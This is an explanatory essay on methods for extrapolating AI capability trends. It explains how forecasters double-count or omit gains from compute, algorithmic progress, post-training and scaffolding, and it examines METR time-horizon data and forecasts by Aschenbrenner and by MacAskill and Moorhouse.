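# Avoiding double-counting when extrapolating AI capability trends

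## What do forecasters add up when they extrapolate AI progress?

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress start from a trend. Some forecasters extend the growth of resources used for AI, chiefly computing power, while others extend results, such as scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Many then adjust the trend for developments they expect to matter, such as longer reasoning, tool use, and AI systems that help with AI research. A forecaster double-counts a gain by adding it to a trend that already includes it. The opposite mistake, leaving out a gain that the trend does not include, makes the forecast too low.

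It can be hard to tell whether a gain is already in the trend. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents (models set up to take many steps on their own) can complete. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, this length had doubled about every 210 days over the long run and about every 185 days in 2024. Going into 2025, Greenblatt thought a jump well above the trend was plausible because AI companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked, and were applying it to software agents. With such a jump, models might have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. No jump that large occurred, though the doubling time for 2025 fell to around 135 days. Greenblatt noted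 that a single bump from o3, a model OpenAI released that April, could account for the difference.

One reader who commented on the post thought the trend already included the bonus for agents. In this reader's view, the fast recent doubling came from easy early gains from RL on coding and from models thinking longer, so more of the same would probably continue the fast trend, not speed it up again. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, responds to the fallback argument that RL runs so far had used poor practice environments and that good ones would soon bring the real jump. It calls such a jump unlikely because the existing trend already reflects improving environments.

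The missing jump doesn't prove them right, though, because RL may have delivered less than people hoped. Greenblatt himself raises the possibility of diminishing returns. We would need to know what drove the earlier progress to tell whether the trend already included RL's gains or those gains were smaller than expected.

### The drivers of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimate that it grew by a factor of at least 10,000 between GPT-2 (2019) and the leading models of early 2025. Forecasters like to count such growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because they can then add gains instead of multiplying them. A factor of 10,000 is four OOMs.

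Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard example is the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to the transformer, which most current language models use. The term usually covers better data as well. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, suggests that data quality may account for most of what people credit to algorithms, because developers filter their text more carefully, mix it better and generate some of it with other models. One example it gives is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute another developer used to train BERT, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that was not counted.

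Post-training is all the training after the initial text-prediction stage (pre-training). Reasoning models are the prominent example, since developers use RL to train them to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs a model. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes using more of it to improve performance, and thinks this practice has probably sped up progress in general. Benchmark results from Epoch AI include a clear example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 22% on a mock mathematics contest without extended thinking, 47% with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), and 58% with a budget of 64,000.

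Scaffolds are the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. With access to a command line, for example, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

These categories overlap. A reasoning model is a product of post-training, which uses training compute, and much of the benefit appears only when the model uses more inference compute. Timing doesn't help to separate them either because, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of the recent acceleration, developers scaled up inference, relied more on RL and began to have models produce reasoning tokens within the same few months. AI assistance with research works through the other drivers, for instance by helping people find a better training method sooner.

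### A common unit for unlike gains

To add the gains from bigger computers to the gains from better algorithms, forecasters need a common unit, and they usually use training compute. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and capability on the vertical axis, the curve for a given method rises to the right because more compute produces more capability. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the whole curve to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

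Suppose the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 10²⁴, a tenfold efficiency gain. A developer who now trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the new method gets the result that the old method would have given with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model's effective compute is therefore 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. This is thirty times the effective compute of the old method's 10²⁵ FLOP run, an increase of about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). About half an OOM comes from the extra training compute and one OOM from the better method.

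A compute-equivalent gain measures a single improvement in the same way, as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. The improvement doesn't have to involve training. If a new scaffold raises a model's score as much as a five times larger training run would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains for individual post-training improvements in 2023, and the essay from Epoch AI summarises their results as usually between 5 and 30.

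Many improvements seem to depend on scale, but this picture treats the shift as parallel, meaning the same at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, might bring a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Either figure means little without the scale. Distillation doesn't fit the picture either, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but doesn't by itself take a student model past the best teacher available.

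### Two measures of results

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. For what comes out, two measures dominate the forecasting literature.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. The scale is abstract, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. In one set of results from Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Equal gains on the index can correspond to very unequal gains on any one test, because expected test scores follow an S-shaped curve. On the mock mathematics contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7%, OpenAI's o1, at 141 on the index, scored 73%, and GPT-5 scored 87%. The 11-point index gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 came with a gain of 66 percentage points on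 the test, while the 9-point gain from o1 to GPT-5 came with only 14, because scores were nearing the maximum. The index exists partly to avoid this problem. Its values also change slightly between editions (o3 appears at 144 in one of Epoch AI's tables and at 147 in another), so it is safest to compare models within the same edition.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. One of their tasks of about that length is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and the model can still fail tasks of that length. Horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long. Horizons also don't carry over directly to ordinary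 jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times those on OpenAI's real internal work and 41 times those on Google's.

Forecasters measure growth in time horizon in doublings, and Kwa and colleagues found one about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, doublings are not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for AI varies with human time on 228 tasks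 and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw the horizon grow quickly through the easier range could wrongly attribute the growth to a new driver of progress rather than to the tasks.

### Extending the causes or extending the result

An input trend is a trend in something that causes performance, such as training compute or algorithmic efficiency. A forecast built from input trends adds up the causes and converts the total into capability. An outcome trend is a trend in measured performance, whatever caused it, and a forecast built from one extends that trend into the future. Trends in the ECI and the time horizon are both outcome trends.

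In a forecast from inputs, each driver needs its own entry. Say a forecaster expects training compute to grow fourfold a year and pre-training methods to become three times as efficient each year. Over two years, effective compute would grow by about 2.2 OOMs. If the forecaster also expects post-training to bring a compute-equivalent gain of ten, the total is 3.2 OOMs, so leaving post-training out would understate it by one OOM. Counting post-training separately is legitimate as long as the figure for methods covers only pre-training. Some published estimates of algorithmic progress do, but others include part of post-training, so the forecaster has to check. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses this type of argument throughout, considering how much computing power companies have available for RL, how quickly they can build training environments and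 how much room remains for better algorithms.

A forecaster who extrapolates an outcome trend can count post-training twice. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A forecaster might double this figure to nearly 40 hours because post-training will make models better agents. But METR had measured agents all along, and developers had been training models to act as agents while the trend was forming, so the extrapolation already includes gains from such training and the doubling counts them again. Kwa and colleagues even suggest that this training could explain why growth may have been faster since 2024.

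Adding gains from agent training on top of the trend would be fair only if the forecaster expected those gains to arrive faster than they had in the past, and then the forecaster should add only the excess. Kwa and colleagues instead ask whether agent training will raise the growth rate or was a one-time boost that will fade. They lean towards a higher rate and do not add the gains separately.

How much double-counting distorts a forecast depends on whether it affects the starting horizon or the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the long-run trend, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, would reach month-long tasks in about 4.8 years. A one-off error of a factor of two in the horizon moves that date by only 0.6 years. If the double-counted gain instead raises the growth rate enough to halve the doubling time, the date comes forward by 2.4 years.

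A forecast that adds no bonuses can still be wrong. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one, which was a judgement about the slope and added no new driver. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite was close to its ceiling by then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

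Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back on a similar forecasting error. His March 2025 article gave four drivers (pre-training, RL, inference compute and scaffolds) as reasons to expect the trend to continue, which does not double-count them. His forecasts were still too low. He later predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd attributes much of the error to his choice of trend. His forecasts often fell halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one since 2024, and progress stayed on the faster one.

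## How does a forecast come to count the same gain twice?

The slope of any trend a forecaster extends combines the effects of several drivers in a single number. Double-counting usually starts when the forecaster loses track of which drivers that number already includes.

### Why the drivers add up

Suppose three things determine a model's effective compute: its training compute (C), the efficiency of its pre-training methods and data (E), and the compute-equivalent gain from post-training, tools and longer thinking (P). Effective compute is the product C × E × P. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a simple model of the time horizon H is

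log H = a + b × (log C + log E + log P)

Here a sets the starting level, and b is the number of OOMs that the horizon gains for each OOM of effective compute. Over a year, log H grows by b times the combined growth of the three terms. If training compute grows fourfold, pre-training becomes three times as efficient and the third factor doubles, effective compute grows 24-fold, or 1.38 OOMs. If the horizon grows eightfold in the same year (0.90 OOMs), b is about 0.65. A graph of horizons shows only the 0.90, which is the total of all three contributions and would also include the effect of any unlisted fourth driver.

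Capability could be any rising function of the sum, linear or not. The slope of the capability trend at a given moment would be the steepness of that function times the drivers' total growth.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this structure to estimate progress in pre-training. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law in which prediction error falls as parameters and training data increase. They assumed that better methods multiply both quantities by factors that rise exponentially with the calendar year. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

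In Ho and colleagues' preferred model, better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Compute budgets doubled about every six months. Adding the two rates (1/8.4 + 1/6 doublings a month) gives a doubling of effective compute about every 3.5 months. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithms contributed a factor of roughly 22,000 and compute a factor of about a million, for a combined factor of about 22 billion, or 4.3 + 6 = 10.3 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000 figure because it is an extrapolation and their data show no gain as large as even 10,000.

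Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. In their model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so when a forecast adds gains from compute to gains from algorithms, both can have the same cause.

### Adding a part to the total

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, found that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Rounded to four months, that is three doublings a year, so horizons grow 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two.

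If a forecaster adds a further factor of two a year "for reasoning", growth becomes 16-fold a year and 256-fold in two years. The plain trend reaches 256-fold eight months later, after two more doublings. The difference looks larger in working time. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The plain trend's two-year growth of 64-fold would bring that to about 340 hours, or two months of full-time work, while 256-fold growth would bring it to about eight months.

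The measured trend already includes gains from reasoning, because METR's estimates include o3, a reasoning model, with a time horizon of 121 minutes. The trend also includes gains from tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and let the agent work up to a limit on tokens and time.

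When the growth rate includes the bonus, the forecast gets another four months ahead of the trend each year and reaches a 64-fold gain after 18 months instead of 24.

### Inputs that cover the same gain

A forecast built from inputs can count the same gain twice if two of the inputs overlap, even though it has no measured total to add to. The overlap usually involves the figure for algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues deliberately left chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and search methods out of their estimate of about 3-fold a year, so a forecaster can multiply it by a separate factor for post-training without counting those gains twice.

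MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the 2023 to 2025 models that used training compute most efficiently. It estimates that efficiency grows 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. A forecaster who takes the 16 and multiplies it by 3 for post-training therefore counts those gains twice. The 3 is a yearly rate that Epoch AI lists as an informal estimate from Anthropic with no reasoning behind it. The forecast now has efficiency growing 48-fold a year, and after three years the extra factor of 3 has made its effective compute 27 times too high.

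Dividing 16 by 3 doesn't isolate the contribution of post-training either, since the two studies cover different years and use different methods. Epoch AI notes that three estimates, including one by Whitfill and colleagues, capture some gains from post-training but probably reflect mostly pre-training, because developers publish so little about post-training compute. For such estimates, the right extra factor lies between 1 and 3. If the estimate already includes half of the post-training gain, measured in orders of magnitude, the factor should be the square root of 3, about 1.7. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the forecaster should use a range of factors.

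Double-counting is easier to miss when the gain comes from better data. Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cleaner text, so their 3-fold figure includes both. A forecaster who assumes from the paper's title that the figure is purely algorithmic, and then adds a factor for data quality, counts the data gain twice.

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* raises an estimate of software progress by 33%, to 6.3-fold a year, because some improvements bring larger gains at larger scale, though it describes the size of this adjustment as highly uncertain. The adjustment may count the same gain twice, depending on where the original estimate came from. If that estimate came from real models whose training compute was growing over time, it would already include part of the extra gain.

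### Measuring with one list and forecasting with another

A forecaster can also double-count by switching between two lists of drivers, even if both lists are correct. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean gains from releasing abilities a model already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or use tools. Over some past period, compute and algorithms might together have contributed 5 orders of magnitude and unhobbling another 2, while capability rose by some amount G.

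To estimate how much capability one OOM adds, the forecaster divides the past gain G by 5, counting only the OOMs from compute and algorithms because scaling laws deal with those. They then expect the same progress again, but this time they also count the 2 OOMs from unhobbling, for a total of 7. The forecast is 7 × G/5 = 1.4G, although the same 7 OOMs produced only G last time. The extra 40% appears because the gain per OOM, G/5, already included the gain from unhobbling.

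Either list works if the forecaster uses it for both dividing and multiplying, since G/7 × 7 and G/5 × 5 both equal G. The opposite switch, dividing by 7 and multiplying by 5, gives about 0.71G and makes the forecast too low.

The two consistent methods give different forecasts when the mix of drivers changes. If the next period brings 5 OOMs of compute and algorithms but only 1 of unhobbling, the longer list gives 6/7 of G, while the shorter one still gives G because it assumes that unhobbling keeps pace. It is reasonable to prefer the longer list only where someone has measured unhobbling, since guessing that it contributed 2 OOMs can distort the forecast as much as leaving it out.

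### One observation behind two parameters

METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023, or about 1.9 and 2.8 doublings a year. A forecaster might use the faster rate of 2.8 as the base rate, then add 0.9 doublings a year on a separate line of the spreadsheet for the boost from agent training, citing the same speed-up. This brings the total to 3.7. The data support a base rate of 2.8 with no boost, or a base rate of 1.9 with a boost of 0.9, but not a total of 3.7. After two years, the forecast time horizon is about three and a half times too long.

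This mistake is tempting because data on AI progress tend to show totals more reliably than parts. Ho and colleagues point out that the contributions of better algorithms and larger scale are hard to separate because developers introduced both at the same time. In the Epoch AI essay, one of them recalls that even the split within software progress was unstable. Most of the gain seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but after small changes to the fitting procedure it sometimes seemed to come from parameters instead. The overall efficiency estimate was much more stable. Combining a high value for data from one fit with a high value for parameters from another gives a total that neither fit supports.

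Two datasets can also overlap so much that they amount to one observation. METR's older task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and its newer suite gave 131 days. The newer suite takes 155 of its 228 tasks from the older one, some in revised form, and the models are mostly the same, so the second estimate isn't independent confirmation of fast growth. When METR rescored existing models, two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, so the fall from 165 to 131 days doesn't mean that AI sped up between the two estimates.

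### When two changes help each other

The log-sum treats each driver's contribution as independent of the others. Reasoning models are an obvious reason to doubt this, because extra thinking time is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to use it. Here are some invented test scores for a model with and without each of two changes:

| | Short thinking | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 20% | 22% |
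| New training | 25% | 60% |

Together the changes add 40 percentage points. If we introduce the new training first, it gets credit for 5 points and longer thinking gets credit for 35. If we introduce longer thinking first, it gets credit for 2 points and the new training gets credit for 38. The credit each change gets depends on the order in which we count them, even though the four scores are the same.

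Testing each change alone shows gains of 5 and 2 points, a total of 7, which misses the 33 points that appear only when the changes are combined. Removing each change from the finished model lowers performance by 38 and 35 points, a total of 73, which counts those 33 points twice. The second result matters for forecasting because researchers often report ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much performance falls. The sum of ablation results from several papers can exceed the whole improvement.

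Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, faced this problem with three drivers of progress in image recognition: algorithms, compute and data, which allow six orders. They used the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each driver's contribution over all the orders. In the example above, this method gives training (5 + 38)/2 = 21.5 points and longer thinking (35 + 2)/2 = 18.5, which add up to 40. For most of the pairs of image models they compared, algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement and compute for 30% to 55%.

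Shapley averaging makes the parts add up to the total, but a part's share can differ from what that part would add alone. New training without longer thinking still adds 5 points, although its Shapley share is 21.5. A forecaster who expects one driver to stall therefore can't just subtract that driver's Shapley share.

The split also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A common alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Switching to log-odds only changes training's share in the example from 54% to 55%. Erdil and Besiroglu also found little change when they repeated their analysis this way. The choice of scale matters more near the top of a test. If one improvement raises a score from 50% to 90% and the next raises it to 99%, the gains are 40 and 9 percentage points. But the odds go from 1 to 9 to 99, so the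 first improvement multiplies them by 9 and the second by 11.

Some interactions disappear on another scale. Suppose new training alone lengthens a horizon from 10 minutes to 20, longer thinking alone lengthens it to 30, and both together lengthen it to 60. Training adds 10 minutes if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, but it doubles the horizon either way, so there is no interaction on a log scale. This is a good reason to start with the log-sum, although the test scores in the table still show a large interaction in log-odds.

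Compute and algorithms also interact. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the target accuracy. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but the estimate for 88% was a halving every 0.67 months. Early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach the harder target, so the estimate attributes nearly all of that progress to algorithms. A forecaster who combines that rate with the full gain from growing compute repeats the 73-point mistake.

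*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a log scale, to two innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of such improvements as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress. A forecaster can still extend an outcome trend, since it already includes the interactions between algorithms and compute. Separating the drivers matters when the forecaster expects them to grow in different proportions than before.

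### Leaving out what the trend does not contain

A forecaster trying to avoid double-counting can make the opposite error and leave out gains that the trend doesn't include. A trend includes a driver's effect only to the extent that the driver operated during the measured period, and only at the strength it had then.

If horizons grow by 1.8 doublings a year for five years and a new driver adds 2 more in the sixth, the pace that year is 3.8 and the six-year average is 2.13. If the driver keeps going, the correct addition to the average is 1.67 doublings a year, the part of the driver's effect that the average does not already include. A forecaster who adds the full 2 counts 0.33 doublings a year twice. After two years, that forecast is too high by a factor of 1.6, while a forecast that extends the average and adds nothing is too low by a factor of 10.

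A forecast can depend heavily on which period's growth rate it extrapolates. METR's figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 since 2023 and 196 since 2019. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, a year of growth leads to about 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 at the middle one and 93 at the fastest. Cotra first forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 and later guessed more than 100. The fastest rate gets close to that without any bonus for reasoning or agents, but it is based on the shortest period, and the recent pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending.

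A past trend may also capture only part of a driver's future effect because the driver is accelerating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Suppose AI help made research 5% faster on average over the years behind a trend and will make it 100% faster in the years ahead. The forecaster should then multiply the past pace of research by 2/1.05, or about 1.9. Multiplying by 2 would count the old 5% again, but that is a much smaller mistake than leaving out the acceleration.

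Other gains are missing from the trend because nobody measured them. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228-task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so the suite could measure little further progress. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria. An improvement that mainly helped models with vague instructions would barely affect the trend, and a forecast about ordinary office work would have to add it.

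Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey predictions with results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer-use tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Both clear misses were underestimates, though the comparison covers only one year and a handful of tests.

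The adjustment can also be negative, because a driver already included in the trend may slow down. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 24-fold a year and the horizon eightfold. If growth in training compute drops from fourfold to twofold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold and the horizon only about fivefold. If algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it slows too, and both growth rates fall further.

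## Do forecasts that multiply compute, algorithms and post-training count some gains twice?

Two well-known forecasts estimate AI progress from its inputs. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude of compute, algorithms and "unhobbling", which includes post-training, to argue that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply yearly growth rates for much the same drivers and conclude that capabilities are improving as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Both forecasts count post-training separately from algorithms, so they could count a gain twice if it belongs to both categories.

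### Aschenbrenner's count of OOMs

Aschenbrenner compares the four years from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) with the four years that follow. For the first period, he uses Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 was trained with 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2.

He starts from an algorithmic trend of half an OOM a year, which would give 2 OOMs over four years. He then lowers the bottom of his range to 1 OOM, because GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022. Perhaps only two years of new methods separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, so crediting GPT-4 with four years' worth would include progress that came too late for it.

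| | 2019–2023 | 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner's two totals exclude gains from unhobbling, which come on top of them. He describes both as growth in "base" effective compute, meaning physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and notes in the caption to his main graph that the graph leaves unhobbling out.

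At half an OOM a year each, compute and algorithms can reach about 5 OOMs without unhobbling, because nearly five years separate GPT-4's release in March 2023 from the end of 2027. It's easy to read the chapter differently, since over four years the same rates give only 4 OOMs, and unhobbling might seem to supply the fifth. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of how his predictions have turned out, lists the two half-OOMs and the unhobbling gains together just before giving the total of five.

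Aschenbrenner's estimates for algorithms and unhobbling overlap little in principle, because the half an order of magnitude a year for algorithms comes from studies of image recognition and pre-training. But some of his supporting evidence mixes the two. He shows that the price of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. Better post-training must account for some of that, since by his own figures it raised GPT-4's MATH score from about 50% to 72% with no new base model. He uses the price only to show that large gains are possible. A forecaster who took the rate for algorithms from such prices and then added unhobbling would count post-training twice.

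### What the first jump already included

Aschenbrenner expects another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Whether he counts any gains twice depends on what produced the first jump.

The GPT-4 he describes, which passes school exams and helps him with his daily work, had already benefited from unhobbling. He credits unhobbling with making such models useful at all. He cites METR's tests of GPT-4 on agent tasks, where the base model succeeded on 5%, the version OpenAI released on 20%, and a later version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding on nearly 40%.

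In his summary, about 5 OOMs plus unhobbling produced one jump, and about 5 OOMs plus more unhobbling should produce another. This counts the two periods consistently, and the forecast holds as long as the new unhobbling is worth about as much as the old.

Elsewhere Aschenbrenner writes that a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute will by itself bring another jump of that size, and that unhobbling will also turn chatbots into agents. This credits the whole first jump to 5 OOMs of compute and algorithms, even though chatbot training contributed to it, and then adds the gains from further unhobbling on top. He guesses that unhobbling brings gains of roughly the same magnitude as those from compute and from algorithms, which could mean anything from 1 to 4 OOMs. If it contributes that much in both periods, this method predicts 1.2 to 1.8 jumps, while consistent counting predicts one.

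The chapter supports both readings, and because it gives no separate estimate for unhobbling, nobody can work out how much he expected beyond one jump. Expecting more than one jump isn't necessarily a mistake. He suggests that letting models use 10,000 times as many tokens per problem might be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of pre-training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That ratio comes from experiments with the board game Hex, so it is a long extrapolation. But if he is right, unhobbling may contribute more in the second period than in the first, and a forecaster should add the difference.

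### Does unhobbling have a unit?

Critics of Aschenbrenner's essay object that once its OOMs include unhobbling, they have no meaning outside the essay. Anyone can count FLOP, but when a chatbot learns to use a browser, it is unclear whether compute, effective compute or capability has grown tenfold.

Defenders reply that the unit does have a definition. An unhobbling gain is measured by the extra training compute that would have brought the same improvement. They admit that the estimates are rough but argue that a quantity can be real even if it is hard to measure. The critics accept that chain-of-thought and scaffolding make models better, but they doubt that these gains grow exponentially. If they don't, projecting them in orders of magnitude is unjustified.

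The defenders are describing the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The team searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement matched or beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of its own. For example, Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

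Most of the enhancements studied had gains above 5, and several were above 20, so the range is usually summarized as 5 to 30. Adding one typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The individual figures are uncertain, because many of the models compared were not trained in the most efficient way for their size, and researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well. Chain-of-thought prompting gave a gain of about 9 on some mathematics tests with Google's PaLM, but smaller gains with newer models.

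The definition resolves the critics' objection in cases like chain-of-thought, where a larger model can reach the same score without it. It doesn't work for an agent that browses the web or runs code. A bare language model can't do these things, so no amount of training compute would let it match the agent, and Davidson and colleagues say the measure is then meaningless. Aschenbrenner expects the next unhobbling to be of this kind. Davidson and colleagues also measured individual enhancements, not a rate of improvement over time, so their results can't show whether gains grow exponentially.

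### Why separate gains may not multiply

Few-shot prompting, which gives the model some solved examples, produced a gain of more than 26x on one benchmark. Chain-of-thought produced a gain of about 9x on others. Verification, in which a second model picks the best of 100 candidate answers, produced a gain of more than 26x on a set of mathematical word problems. Multiplying these gains gives over 6,000x, which would rival all the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

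Davidson and colleagues doubt that multiplying the gains from separate enhancements gives a realistic total. They suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements help with the same task, making the combined gain much lower than the product. One likely reason is that enhancements fix the same errors. For example, if step-by-step reasoning prevents an arithmetic error, a verifier no longer needs to catch it. Davidson and colleagues couldn't properly test whether returns diminish because few studies report results for enhancements both separately and together.

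The reported results are mixed. For AlphaCode, a programming system, adding six improvements one after another raised the share of problems that a model solved with 1,000 attempts from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. Two of the six account for all of the net increase, and the last one added nothing.

Google fine-tuned Minerva, its model for mathematics and science, on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Adding this majority vote raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on one benchmark and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on another. The same technique therefore multiplied the gain by 1.2 or by about 700, depending on the test. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high, and a forecaster could hardly apply either factor to AI progress in general.

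### MacAskill and Moorhouse's three factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 13.5-fold, which they round down to "over 10x". A further factor of 3 for post-training gives 40.5, which they report as more than 30.

The factor for compute comes from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers models from 2010 to May 2024 and recommends a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year. Among the ten largest models at any given time, compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The estimate for notable models since early 2022 is 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

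Physical compute shouldn't overlap with algorithmic efficiency, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say it might, because compute estimates for the largest recent training runs are mostly informal and assumptions about efficiency may have influenced them. If an analyst guesses a secret compute budget from how capable the model is, they will mistake better algorithms for more compute.

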